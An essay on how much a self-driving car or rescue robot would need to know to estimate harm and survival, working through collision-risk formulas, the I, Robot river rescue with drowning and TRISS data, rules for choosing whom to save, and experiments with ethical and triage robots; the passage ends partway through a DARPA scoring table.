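# Do self-driving cars need to estimate harm and survival? The information problem in machine ethics

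## What a robot must know in order not to injure anyone

Machine ethics is the study of how machines that act without a human operator ought to treat people. Much of the field is about which values or rules to build in, but it also has an information problem. An instruction not to injure anyone is useless to a machine that cannot tell which of its actions would injure someone. Self-driving cars have made this problem practical. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026), and on every mile software chose how much room to leave the people outside the car.

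The best-known rule against injuring people is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The other two laws, on obeying people and on self-protection, give way to this one. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) wanted to keep the protection of human life as a car's top priority, as Asimov had it, but they also noticed how much the First Law's wording assumes.

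Suppose a car is following a cyclist down a two-lane street, and a van starts to pull out of a side road in front of the cyclist. To avoid hitting the cyclist, the car needs to know where the cyclist is and will be over the next few seconds, and whether its own path leads there. Slowing down is nearly always enough. The duty not to let the cyclist come to harm through inaction requires much more information. The car must forecast a crash between the van and the cyclist, judge how badly it would hurt the cyclist, and work out whether anything it could do would help. Sounding the horn might stop the van, but it might also startle the cyclist into swerving into the car's path.

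Read literally, the law is also too broad. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that it would forbid sudden braking, even to avoid a collision, because sudden braking gives the passengers whiplash. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a home robot that might stop its owner from going out into traffic, although a person kept indoors can come to harm too. The sensible solution is to compare harms, such as whiplash and a crash, which requires the robot to have some idea of how large and how likely each harm is.

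### Perceive, predict, plan

Engineers usually describe a self-driving car's software as a chain of steps, as Waymo does for its own system. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of what is around the car. Prediction works out the many paths that each nearby road user might take. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) includes a fourth component, control, which carries out the plan.

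Each step adds uncertainty. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) attributes uncertainty in perception to sensor noise and to the limits of the algorithms that interpret sensor data. An object's position or type may be uncertain. Gerdes and Thornton added that even a correct label such as "cyclist" may leave out the person's posture and orientation, which affect what a collision would do to them. Sensors have improved since 2016, and Waymo now says its lidar has millimetre precision. But even precise measurements of a person's shape provide little information about their age or bone strength.

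Prediction is harder, because the people involved have not yet acted. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) works through a case at an intersection without traffic lights. The software assigns a probability to each manoeuvre that the other driver may intend (straight on, left or right) and forecasts a path for each, with errors that build up over the forecast. The probability that the other driver would go straight on was 79%. In that case, the probability of a collision was 42%, above the 1% that the designers allowed. The software therefore confined the car to the part of its lane before the other vehicle's path, and the car gave way.

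All of these errors affect the planner's choice, as does the error in the car's estimate of its own position. Ignoring uncertainty is dangerous. In simulated trials at the same kind of intersection, a planner that treated its forecasts as certain collided in 36% of runs, while Xu and colleagues' system never collided. Measuring uncertainty badly can also make a car swerve unnecessarily. Shah and colleagues tested one planner with two different predictors. In a scene they illustrate, the predictor that ignored doubts about what each object was produced poor forecasts, and the car swerved hard to avoid the collisions they predicted. With the predictor that accounted for those doubts, the car stayed smoothly in its lane.

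In the intersection example, the car gave way because a collision was too likely. It did not estimate injury, so its calculation would have been the same if the other vehicle had been empty.

The chain of steps is now a simplification. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path, while a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network may contain no explicit forecast for an engineer to inspect, let alone an estimate of harm.

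### Collision, injury, harm and death

A collision is contact between the car and something else, and many collisions hurt nobody. An injury is damage to a body, and hard braking can cause one without a collision. Harming someone means making them worse off, though philosophers disagree about what to compare their condition with. Death is narrower than any of these, so a robot that considers only chances of survival will count it as a complete success when someone survives with a broken spine.

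The same collision can be more severe for one person than for another. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collision between a cyclist and a car, which is far worse for the cyclist than for the people inside the car.

Injuries have a standard scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) first published in 1969. AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* explains that the scale codes the type, location and severity of a single injury, and that severity runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal) and takes account of the threat to life. A 6 does not mean that the person died, and people do die of injuries with lower scores. Because one person can have several injuries, road-safety statistics often use only the score of the worst one, the Maximum AIS (MAIS). The European Commission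 gives MAIS3+, a worst injury scoring 3 or more, as a common definition of a serious road injury. *What is the official definition of a serious road injury?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, includes fractures of the base of the skull and of the hip among its examples of a 3.

The scale is awkward for a car to use. It is ordinal, so it ranks injuries without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The scores have to be converted into some other number before they can be used in arithmetic, and that conversion is partly a value judgement. The European Commission lists three ways for countries to count MAIS3+ casualties, and all of them use hospital data. To estimate MAIS before an impact, a car would have to predict the result of a medical examination.

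### Risk as probability times harm

Planning software usually represents harm as a number from 0 to 1. Risk combines that number with the chance that the collision happens. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) writes it as

R = P × H

where P is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm if it occurs. The software computes R at each moment along a planned path and keeps the highest value.

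In a version of the earlier example without the van, the car can either overtake the cyclist closely within its lane or cross the centre line and risk meeting an oncoming car. The figures below are invented and assume one person in each car.

| | Overtake closely | Cross the centre line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of collision | 0.001 (with the cyclist) | 0.002 (with an oncoming car) |
| Harm to the other person | 0.6 | 0.1 |
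| Risk to the other person | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Harm to the car's passenger | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Total risk | 0.00061 | 0.0004 |

A car that minimised the probability of a collision would overtake closely. A car that minimised total risk would cross the line, because a collision there is twice as likely but much less harmful. A car that minimised only its passenger's risk would go back to overtaking closely. So the harm figures can reverse the choice, and so can the decision about whose harm to count. (The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, which is better than either column. Many apparent dilemmas in traffic have an option like this.)

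Estimating the severity of a collision takes more information than estimating its probability. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, note that if severity is constant, only the probability of a collision is left to compute. Software needs the positions and headings of two vehicles of known size to decide whether they touch. To estimate severity, it also needs to know their speeds and which part of one vehicle strikes which part of the other.

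The choice of whose risk to count can matter in practice. In their study of perspectives, Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenarios and compared a car that minimised only its own risk with one that balanced everyone's. The second car's own risk was about 7.5 to 8.7% higher, but the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3% lower. These figures measure modelled risk, so they are only as reliable as the severity model used.

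### Costs and constraints

The planner has to reduce all of this to one path. One tool is a cost function, a formula that scores every candidate path so that the planner can pick the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton begin with a car that has to follow a desired line:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from the line at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights the engineers choose. A larger C₂ gives gentler steering and lets the car stray further from the line. An engineer could add a term for damage to people, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that this would require "massive amounts of information" about the surrounding objects and a way to estimate the outcomes of collisions.

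The other tool is a constraint, a limit that the path must satisfy whatever its score. Ruling out a collision with a pedestrian is cleaner than penalizing it a million times more heavily than a jerk of the wheel, because such lopsided weights can make the calculations unstable and produce extreme actions. Many planners combine the two. Shah and colleagues' planner has a cost for leaving its reference path or moving abruptly, and a constraint that keeps the probability of avoiding a collision above a chosen level.

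Gerdes and Thornton saw cost functions and constraints as directly analogous to two families of ethical theory. Minimising a cost function is like consequentialism, which judges an act by its outcomes. Constraints exclude some paths outright, just as deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result. But a cost function is ethically consequentialist only if its terms measure outcomes that matter morally, and the one above measures steering.

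When an obstacle blocks the lane, a car whose software treats the road's centre line as a strict constraint stops and stays there. If the software only penalises crossing the line, the car can go round when nothing is coming. Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint. Engineers handle this with a slack variable, which lets the planner break a constraint but adds a very large penalty for doing so. So even a car built on rules relies on penalties in an emergency, and somebody has to set them. That person could base the penalties on estimates of injury, or on a cruder ranking of what the car would hit, as Gerdes and Thornton do in their rules.

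### Whether a car needs the estimate, and where it could sit

Whether acting ethically requires estimates of harm is a separate question from whether anyone can make them. If braking hard in a straight line is the best response to nearly every emergency, whoever is in front of the car, an accurate injury forecast might be feasible but pointless. If the right choice instead depends on who would survive, and no sensor can measure what determines that, the car would need an estimate it cannot have, and its designers would have to decide how it should act without one.

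*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) gives a useful test, which is that an uncertainty is relevant to a decision if resolving it would change the plan. The paper is about perception, but the test also applies to harm. For the car behind the cyclist, the harm estimates matter if the only choices are the two ways of overtaking, but not if the car can wait.

Engineers can also make the estimate during design and testing, when they have crash records and months to study them. Software making it while driving has only the sensor data and a very short time (Xu and colleagues' system completes a full cycle in 12.7 milliseconds). Engineers can use the estimate to set the weights and constraints or to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. The car then drives according to the result without calculating injuries. Waymo's development process has a place for such judgements. The company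 tests its driving software in simulation, uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving, and releases an improved version only once it has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework.

People can also assess the harm after an event, when investigators and courts may have medical records and measured speeds. Gerdes and Thornton expected control algorithms to face "close scrutiny after the fact" whenever they led to injury or damage. By then the evidence is far better than anything the car had, so it is tempting to blame the car for not using information that did not exist at the time.

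Gerdes and Thornton doubted that engineers would soon build a machine like the robot in the film *I, Robot*, which calculates two people's chances of survival to decide whom to save. They thought building one would be much harder than building a self-driving car. They suggested that a car might not need to deduce harm, and that trying to avoid collisions might be enough.

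## The river rescue in I, Robot: how a survival probability would be calculated

In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a lorry knocks two cars into a river. Detective Del Spooner is in one of them, and a 12-year-old girl, Sarah, is trapped in the other. A robot dives in. Spooner shouts at it to save Sarah, but it pulls him out and she drowns. Charlotte Lozier Institute's *I, Robot (2004)* reports that the robot chose Spooner because he had a 45% chance of survival and Sarah had an 11% chance.

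Spooner never forgives the robot. He concedes that he was "the logical choice" but says, in a line quoted by The Daily Beast, that "an 11 percent probability of survival is more than enough" and that a human being would have known that.

He objects to how the robot used its numbers. But it is also unclear where a machine could get such numbers, and whether these two are the right ones for making the decision.

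### Two figures where the decision needs four

A rescuer can use a survival probability to choose whom to save only if it is conditional on what the rescuer does. "Spooner has a 45% chance" could mean his chance if the robot goes to him first, or his chance if nobody helps him. If 45% is his chance without help, the robot could have chosen the wrong person, because a rescuer does the most good by going to the person whose chance it can raise the most.

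Suppose the film means each person's chance if the robot goes to them first. The robot still needs each person's chance if it goes to the other one first. Write s₁ and s₀ for Spooner's chance when he is and is not the first to be helped, and g₁ and g₀ for Sarah's. The expected number of survivors is s₁ + g₀ if the robot starts with Spooner and g₁ + s₀ if it starts with Sarah. So Sarah should come first, on this measure, whenever

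g₁ + s₀ > s₁ + g₀

The film gives s₁ = 0.45 and g₁ = 0.11. If Sarah has no chance unless the robot goes to her first, then g₀ = 0, and starting with Sarah is better whenever s₀ is above 0.34. The table uses s₀ = 0.40. This value and g₀ = 0 are both invented.

| | Spooner first | Sarah first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spooner's chance | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Sarah's chance | 0 | 0.11 |
| Expected survivors | 0.45 | 0.51 |

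Spooner might have a 40% chance as the second person rescued if his car was sinking slowly, or if the robot could free Sarah quickly and come back. If he was pinned underwater, that chance, s₀, would be close to zero, and the calculation would still favor rescuing him first. We can't tell from the two percentages which was the case.

### What drowning research can supply

*Drowning (BLS)* (Perkins, Olasveengen and colleagues, 2020) is an evidence review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation. It covers which facts available during a search and rescue predict a drowning victim's outcome. The best evidence was for time under water. The table gives the share of people with a good outcome, meaning they left hospital alive and with good brain function.

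| Cut-off | Under water for less | Under water for longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–6 minutes | 943 of 1,075 (87.7%) | 139 of 1,238 (11.2%) |
| 10 minutes | 787 of 1,019 (77.2%) | 36 of 962 (3.7%) |

By coincidence, 11.2% is almost exactly Sarah's figure. If a robot's only information was that getting her out would take more than six minutes, it could have taken its estimate from this table. But the estimate depends heavily on what counts as success. In a smaller group of studies that counted all survivors, including those with brain damage, the survival rate after more than five or six minutes under water was 55.1%.

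*Predicting outcome of drowning at the scene* (Quan, Bierens and colleagues, 2016) pooled 24 studies and also found time under water to be the strongest predictor. Nobody in its data survived more than 25 minutes under water. But Perkins and colleagues mention rare reports of people surviving more than 30 minutes. *The experience of drowning* suggests that very cold water might make this possible, because the brain needs 6 to 7% less oxygen for each degree that the body cools.

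Age and water temperature are not much use for predicting whether a drowning person will survive. Quan and colleagues found no difference in outcome by either, and Perkins and colleagues advise against using them for a prognosis. *Epidemiology, clinical aspects, and management of pediatric drowning* cites a study that found no significant difference between children and adults. So the robot could not have got its low figure for Sarah from her being a child. Her injuries do not explain it either, since the fan wiki TV Tropes describes them as minor. The remaining factor is time, so the robot must have expected to take much longer to free her. Sarah's 11% was then mostly a forecast of the robot's own speed, converted into a percentage using the medical research.

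Time under water is also hard to measure. It starts when water covers the person's face, which may be some time after the car goes in, because a sinking car can hold air. Doctors often have to guess it too. *Good outcome after drowning with prolonged resuscitation* (2026) describes 40 children whose time under water came from accounts collected at the scene. The median was 3 minutes for those who lived and 10 for those who died, but only three died.

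Perkins and colleagues strongly recommend that people managing a search take time under water into account, but they note that nobody had tested it prospectively as a decision rule. Deciding when to stop searching for one person is also easier than the robot's decision. More than 25 minutes under water is a good reason to stop a search, but that threshold doesn't help the robot choose between two people who have each been under water for three minutes.

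### Injuries and the TRISS formula

Spooner was badly hurt in the crash, so the robot would need to estimate his chance of surviving his injuries as well. Hospitals have a formula for this, the Trauma and Injury Severity Score (TRISS), which came out of a large American study of trauma patients. *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults* (2026) reports that it still has "gold standard" status, despite doubts about how well it predicts outcomes today. *Comparison of Injury Severity Score, New Injury Severity Score, Revised Trauma Score* gives the formula:

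P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

b = b₀ + b₁ × RTS + b₂ × ISS + b₃ × A

P is the probability of survival. RTS, the Revised Trauma Score, combines codes from 0 to 4 for consciousness, blood pressure and breathing rate. ISS, the Injury Severity Score, is the sum of the squared Abbreviated Injury Scale scores for the worst injury in each of the three most severely injured body regions. A is 1 for patients aged 55 or over and 0 for younger patients. For blunt injuries, the usual kind in a car crash, the coefficients b₀ to b₃ are −0.4499, 0.8085, −0.0835 and −1.7430.

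Suppose Spooner is drowsy and confused enough to score 12 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, and has a systolic blood pressure of 80 and a normal breathing rate. His codes are 3, 3 and 4, which give an RTS of 6.17 with the standard weights (0.9368, 0.7326 and 0.2908). If his three worst injuries score 5, 4 and 4, his ISS is 25 + 16 + 16 = 57. Then b is −0.22 and P is 0.45, the film's figure.

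These inputs are invented, but they show how sensitive the formula is. Spooner's chance of survival rises to 59% if one of the injuries scored 4 is really a 3, and falls to 27% if it is really a 5. A man of 55 with the same injuries would have a 12% chance.

The formula would also give Sarah a much higher probability of survival than Spooner. With minor injuries and normal vital signs, hers would be above 99%, because TRISS has no term for being under water. A robot would have to combine an estimate for drowning with an estimate for injury. The obvious method, multiplying them, wrongly treats the two dangers as independent, since a lack of oxygen makes a head injury worse.

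TRISS sometimes ranks patients in the wrong order even when doctors have all the inputs. Velonas, Mantas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Trauma and Injury Severity Score (TRISS) Performance*, reviewed 24 studies of intensive-care patients. Most of these studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that the formula gave a randomly chosen survivor a better chance than a randomly chosen patient who died. A coin toss would score 0.5. TRISS scored from 0.78, in an Australian study of 5,237 patients, to 0.96, in an Italian study of 162. TRISS would therefore misorder between 4% and 22% of pairs made up of one survivor and one patient who died, a task close to the robot's ranking of two people.

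A formula can rank people well by risk and still give the wrong percentages. In a Spanish study of 1,405 patients, reviewed by Velonas and colleagues, TRISS predicted too few deaths among patients whose predicted risk of dying was below 60% and too many among those above it. The film gives Spooner a 55% risk of dying and Sarah an 89% risk. If these figures had the same bias, Spooner's true chance of survival would be lower than 45% and Sarah's higher than 11%. A Canadian study and a Thai study in the same review found that TRISS accurately predicted the number of deaths in a group but was not good enough for predicting individual outcomes.

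Part of the trouble may be that the standard coefficients are old. *Comparison of nine trauma scoring systems in prediction of inhospital outcomes* (2024) reports that they come from patients treated between 1982 and 1987. Researchers have since fitted new coefficients to their own patients, so a robot's designers would have to choose among several versions of the formula.

### What the robot could observe

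*The Utstein template for uniform reporting of data following major trauma* notes that TRISS needs measurements taken when the patient arrives in the emergency department, and that it doesn't account for existing illness. The robot in the river has neither those measurements nor the victims' medical histories. It could time how long each car has been under water, see whether someone is moving and hear whether they answer. Spooner's shouting is good evidence that he is conscious and breathing, and the robot might be able to count his breaths if it had a clear view of his chest.

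Blood pressure is harder, since the usual way to measure it is with a cuff. Grading injuries inside the chest or skull takes a scanner, and those grades are what moved Spooner's estimate from 27% to 59%. The robot could probably judge age from a face, but that would hardly help it. As *Quality of pediatric trauma care* points out, the age term in TRISS is zero for everyone under 55, so the formula treats a girl of 12 and a man of 40 alike. (Engineers who have tested real robots on rescue tasks avoided the medical problem by using other robots to stand in for the people.)

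The robot's best-founded estimate would therefore be crude. It could predict how long it would need to free each person, add the time that person had already spent under water, and look up the drowning figures for the total.

### What "45%" can mean for one person

Suppose the robot does this and predicts that Sarah will have been under water for seven minutes. She then belongs to two groups in the same review. Of the people who were under for more than five or six minutes, 11.2% had a good outcome, and of those who were under for less than ten minutes, 77.2% did. Both figures are correct. A figure for only those who were under for between six and ten minutes would fit her better, but the review doesn't give one, and it can't be calculated by subtraction because the two comparisons pool different studies.

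Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because a probability can change with the group of past cases, or reference class, used to calculate it. Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability, including subjectivism, have their own versions of this problem, which is usually seen as a difficulty for frequentism. Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens, and subjectivists treat it as someone's degree of belief. The robot's 45% could mean that 45 out of 100 people like Spooner would live, or that the robot is 45% confident that Spooner will, and both require a choice of which facts about him to use.

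Doctors face the same question with every patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat an individual patient's probability as a degree of belief. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replied that this misses the real difficulty, which is deciding what the belief should take into account.

Narrowing the group does not solve the problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give the example of an insurer estimating whether a customer called Alice will die within a year. No past customer was identical to Alice in every way, so any group the insurer uses must include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose which differences to allow. The same problem would arise for a lightly injured 12-year-old trapped in a sinking car.

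A manufacturer with thousands of robots is in a better position. Roth and Tolbert show that when two models' predictions differ for many people, those cases can be used to reveal that at least one model is wrong and to help correct it. Two equally well-supported models therefore cannot keep differing about a large share of the population. With enough rescues on record, the manufacturer could check whether about 45% of the people its robots gave a 45% chance of survival did survive. If so, that might be enough to justify the robots' policy, but it would not establish a single correct probability for Spooner.

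### How much error the ranking can bear

The film's two figures are 34 points apart. If each could be wrong by up to 17 points, Spooner's chance might be as low as 28% and Sarah's as high as 28%, so any larger margin makes the ranking uncertain. It would still probably be right, because reversing it would take a large overestimate of Spooner's chance and a large underestimate of Sarah's. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the ranking is wrong about 5% of the time when the standard deviation of each is 15 points, and about 11% of the time when it is 20 points. These percentages are approximate because Sarah's chance cannot fall below zero. An error that affects both estimates equally, such as expecting the ambulance too soon, would mostly leave the ranking unchanged.

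Errors of this size are quite plausible. Misjudging one of Spooner's injuries by one grade changed his estimated chance of survival by 14 points in one direction and 18 in the other, and the choice between two groups of drowning victims changed Sarah's by 66 points.

The choice of whom to rescue first is much more sensitive to errors in the estimates than the ranking of who is likelier to survive. In the earlier table, going to Sarah first was better by 0.06 expected survivors, but the answer would reverse if Spooner's chance as the second person rescued were 33% instead of 40%. A robot could therefore be almost certain that Spooner was likelier to survive than Sarah and still not know whom to help first.

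### Rules for choosing whom to save

Even perfectly accurate survival probabilities would not determine whom the robot should save, because there are several defensible rules for using them. The simplest assumption here is that whoever the robot leaves behind will die.

The robot's rule seems to have been to maximise the expected number of survivors. To follow it, the robot only has to rank the options correctly, so quite poor estimates are enough when one option is much better than the other. When the options are nearly equal, a tiny error can reverse the choice, but the wrong choice is then only slightly worse.

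TV Tropes takes Spooner to mean that a human being would have put a child before an adult. One way to build this in is to count Sarah's survival for more than his. The weight would have to be above 45/11, or about 4.1, to reverse the robot's choice, which is a lot. If Sarah could expect another 70 years of life and Spooner another 45, counting years instead of lives would give her a weight of only about 1.6. The threshold also depends on the smaller and shakier of the two figures. If Sarah's chance was really 6% she would need a weight of 7.5, and if it was 16% a weight of 2.8 would do. (German law would not let a self-driving car use a weight like this at all.)

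But Spooner's remark that 11% is "more than enough" suggests a different rule, one that involves no multiplication. He seems to think that a rescuer should go to the child unless her case is hopeless. To follow this rule, the robot would only have to tell a small chance from none, and the finding that nobody survived more than 25 minutes under water would nearly be enough for that.

Lotteries are the other family of rules. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined having a drug that could save either five people or one person who needed the whole supply. He said he would flip a coin, even with fifty people on one side. He argued that each person stands to lose their own life, and that nobody suffers a loss five times as great because four others die too. "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" he asked. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that more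 people should count for more because everyone gets equal weight.

Taurek's case was about numbers of people, whereas the river rescue involves two individuals with different chances of survival. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, extended Taurek's argument to a case much like the river rescue. Smith and Jones are both drowning, and a rescuer who can try to save only one of them has a 10% chance of saving Smith and a 20% chance of saving Jones. Lawlor thought Taurek would have to toss a coin here too, because going to Jones is better for Jones but worse for Smith, and Taurek did not accept that either outcome was better overall.

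Lawlor thought that giving everyone a chance and succeeding in a rescue both have some value, and that the difference between the two people's chances of survival decides which matters more. A coin toss would be reasonable if the chances were 19.9% and 20%, but absurd if they were 0.01% and 99.99%. The film's 11% and 45% lie between these cases, and Lawlor did not say how large the difference must be to make a coin toss unreasonable.

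An equal chance of being chosen is also different from an equal chance of surviving. A referee pointed out to Lawlor that a rescuer who wanted to equalise survival could tie bricks to his own feet before swimming out to Jones, lowering Jones's chance to 10% as well. Nobody wants a rescuer to do that. A robot could equalise survival by using a lottery that favours the person who is harder to save, but this would still greatly reduce the chance that anyone survives. The table applies each method to the film's figures.

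| Rule | Chance the robot goes to Sarah | Spooner survives | Sarah survives | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest chance first | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Lottery in proportion to chances | 20% | 36% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| Equal chances of survival | 80% | 9% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Child first | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0.11 |

The coin toss needs no probabilities, apart from some assurance that neither person is beyond help. The proportional lottery does need them, but a small error changes the odds slightly and doesn't reverse the decision. Lawlor objected to weighted lotteries because the unlikely result sometimes comes up. If the lottery picks one person over a million, the rescuer has to let the million die or admit that there was no point in holding the lottery. This objection is much weaker when there is one person on each side.

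Spooner also ordered the robot to save the girl. In Asimov's laws, the First Law overrides the duty to obey, but it does not rank one person's life above another's, and someone would come to harm whichever person the robot saved. The robot could reasonably have treated Spooner's order as decisive, since he was giving up only his own claim to be rescued. To do so, it would have needed to hear him and judge that he meant it, but not to estimate anyone's chance of survival.

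The drowning research supports a cruder rule fairly well, in which the robot starts with whoever it can free sooner and then goes back for the other. Survival falls so steeply with time under water that this will often pick the person with the better chance, and it also keeps the second person's wait short. Under this rule the robot would probably still have gone to Spooner first, but it would have needed to compare only two rescue times, without considering blood pressure or injury grades or choosing a reference class.

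## Rescue robots put to the test

Real robots have attempted both parts of the film's rescue, but never together. In one set of experiments, a robot had to choose whom to save, but its designers told it exactly where the danger was. In a series of American competitions, robots had to work out how badly people were hurt but did not have to rescue anyone.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put a small wheeled robot, called A after Asimov, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a hole 60 centimetres square. The hole existed only in software, and A received the hole's position as data. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could steer around obstacles but had no information about the hole and started out heading straight for it.

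A chose where to go with a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that ran every half second. Each run had four steps:

1. List A's possible actions. These were moves to any of 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's goal.
2. Simulate the next ten seconds of each action, for H as well as for A. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so 30 simulations just fitted into half a second.
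3. Score the danger to A and the danger to H.
4. Apply a rule to the scores and pass the result to the software that drove A. Robohub compares the engine to a governor, because it blocks bad actions and leaves the driving to the robot's ordinary controller.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case that has one robot, one person and four actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

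| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here that means going right and bumping into the person, which breaks the first half of Asimov's First Law to keep the second half.

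This rule needs very little information about harm. It compares scores without adding or multiplying them, so it would work just as well if a collision scored 1 and the hole scored 2. It also sets no limit on what the robot gives up. Read literally, it would send the robot into the hole to reduce the person's danger from 4 to 3.

The working robot had 30 actions to score, so it used a smoother version. One function favoured moves towards A's goal, and a second, stronger one favoured moves towards any robot in imminent danger. The engine added the two at each point on the grid and then accounted for the danger predicted for every robot.

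### One robot in danger, then two

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. With H in the arena, A left its usual path as soon as the simulation showed H falling in, and cut across in front of H. Each time, H's own collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post of the same title that the team wanted more to report than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a third robot, H2, as far from the hole as H. They gave A no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma.

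In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both robots 3 times and neither robot 14 times. A clearly had time to save one, but it would start towards one robot, switch to the other, and reach neither before they got to the hole. Winfield called this dithering, though he later conceded to a commenter that this was "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence", since the robot has no mind.

This happened because A's controller was stateless. It kept no record of which rescue A had begun, and every half second the engine compared the two afresh. When they were equally urgent, a tiny change in position could reverse its choice. A saved H or H2 in the other 19 runs mostly by luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A was already on its way when the second appeared.

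A more detailed measure of harm would not have helped. A's definition was complete for its tiny world, in which harm meant falling into the hole, and the two robots were in equal danger. Another commenter on Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots faced with equal harms choose at random and then stick to the choice. Sticking to the choice matters more than making it at random, because a robot that tossed a new coin every half second would waver just as badly. In the 33 runs, A saved 22 robots out of 66. If it had tossed a coin once at the start of each run and stuck to the result, it would probably have saved at least 33.

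### The designers' doubts

Winfield and colleagues did not claim that their robot was ethical in any sense a philosopher would accept. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says he built a consequentialist machine because a simulation can estimate consequences. He found it much harder to see how to build a robot that followed duties or virtues. Winfield and Vanderelst kept this approach in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, using internal simulations instead of verifying logical statements as earlier designs had.

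In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with "very limited ethics" and far from practical use. One robot mediated between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It detected how loudly the patient spoke, whether the patient stood up to leave and whether the adviser asked them to take a medicine. It could also warn that the patient had reacted badly to that medicine before. These cues are proxies for distress or harm and are much easier to detect.

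They also report an objection that such machines are merely "safety plus", an extension of ordinary safe behaviour. They reply that pulling a distracted child back from a hole in the pavement is a moral act as well as a safe one because of the intention behind it, and that a robot can carry out its designers' good intentions. That may settle what to call the robot, but it doesn't solve the information problem. A robot among real people would have to perceive that someone is at risk and what the risk is, which they call non-trivial "even in controlled environments". A frail old person is in more danger than a fit one, but in less danger if a nurse is in the room. A didn't have to work any of this out, because it was given motion-tracking data and a map of the hole.

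### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, drones and ground robots search a mock disaster and report on the casualties without touching them. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists competitions in September 2024, September 2025 and November 2026. The first used volunteers and mannequins as casualties. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes its three scenes, each lasting up to 30 minutes: an open battlefield, a convoy ambush and an airplane crash.

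The robots have to collect medical evidence from a distance. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods tested by PRONTO, the University of Pennsylvania's team. A drone finds people and wheeled robots drive up to them. To measure heart rate, a camera films bare skin for ten seconds, and software looks for the faint colour changes caused by pulsing blood. Radar can detect heartbeat and breathing. A speaker plays instructions and a microphone records any reply. An AI model analyses images and sound to look for injuries.

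DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for 2025 sets out what a team had to report about each casualty and what each answer was worth.

| Sign | Possible answers | Points if right | Points if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe bleeding | Present, absent | 4 | −2 |
| Respiratory distress | Present, absent | 4 | −2 |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute, to within 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | Breaths per minute, to within 3 | 1 | 0 |
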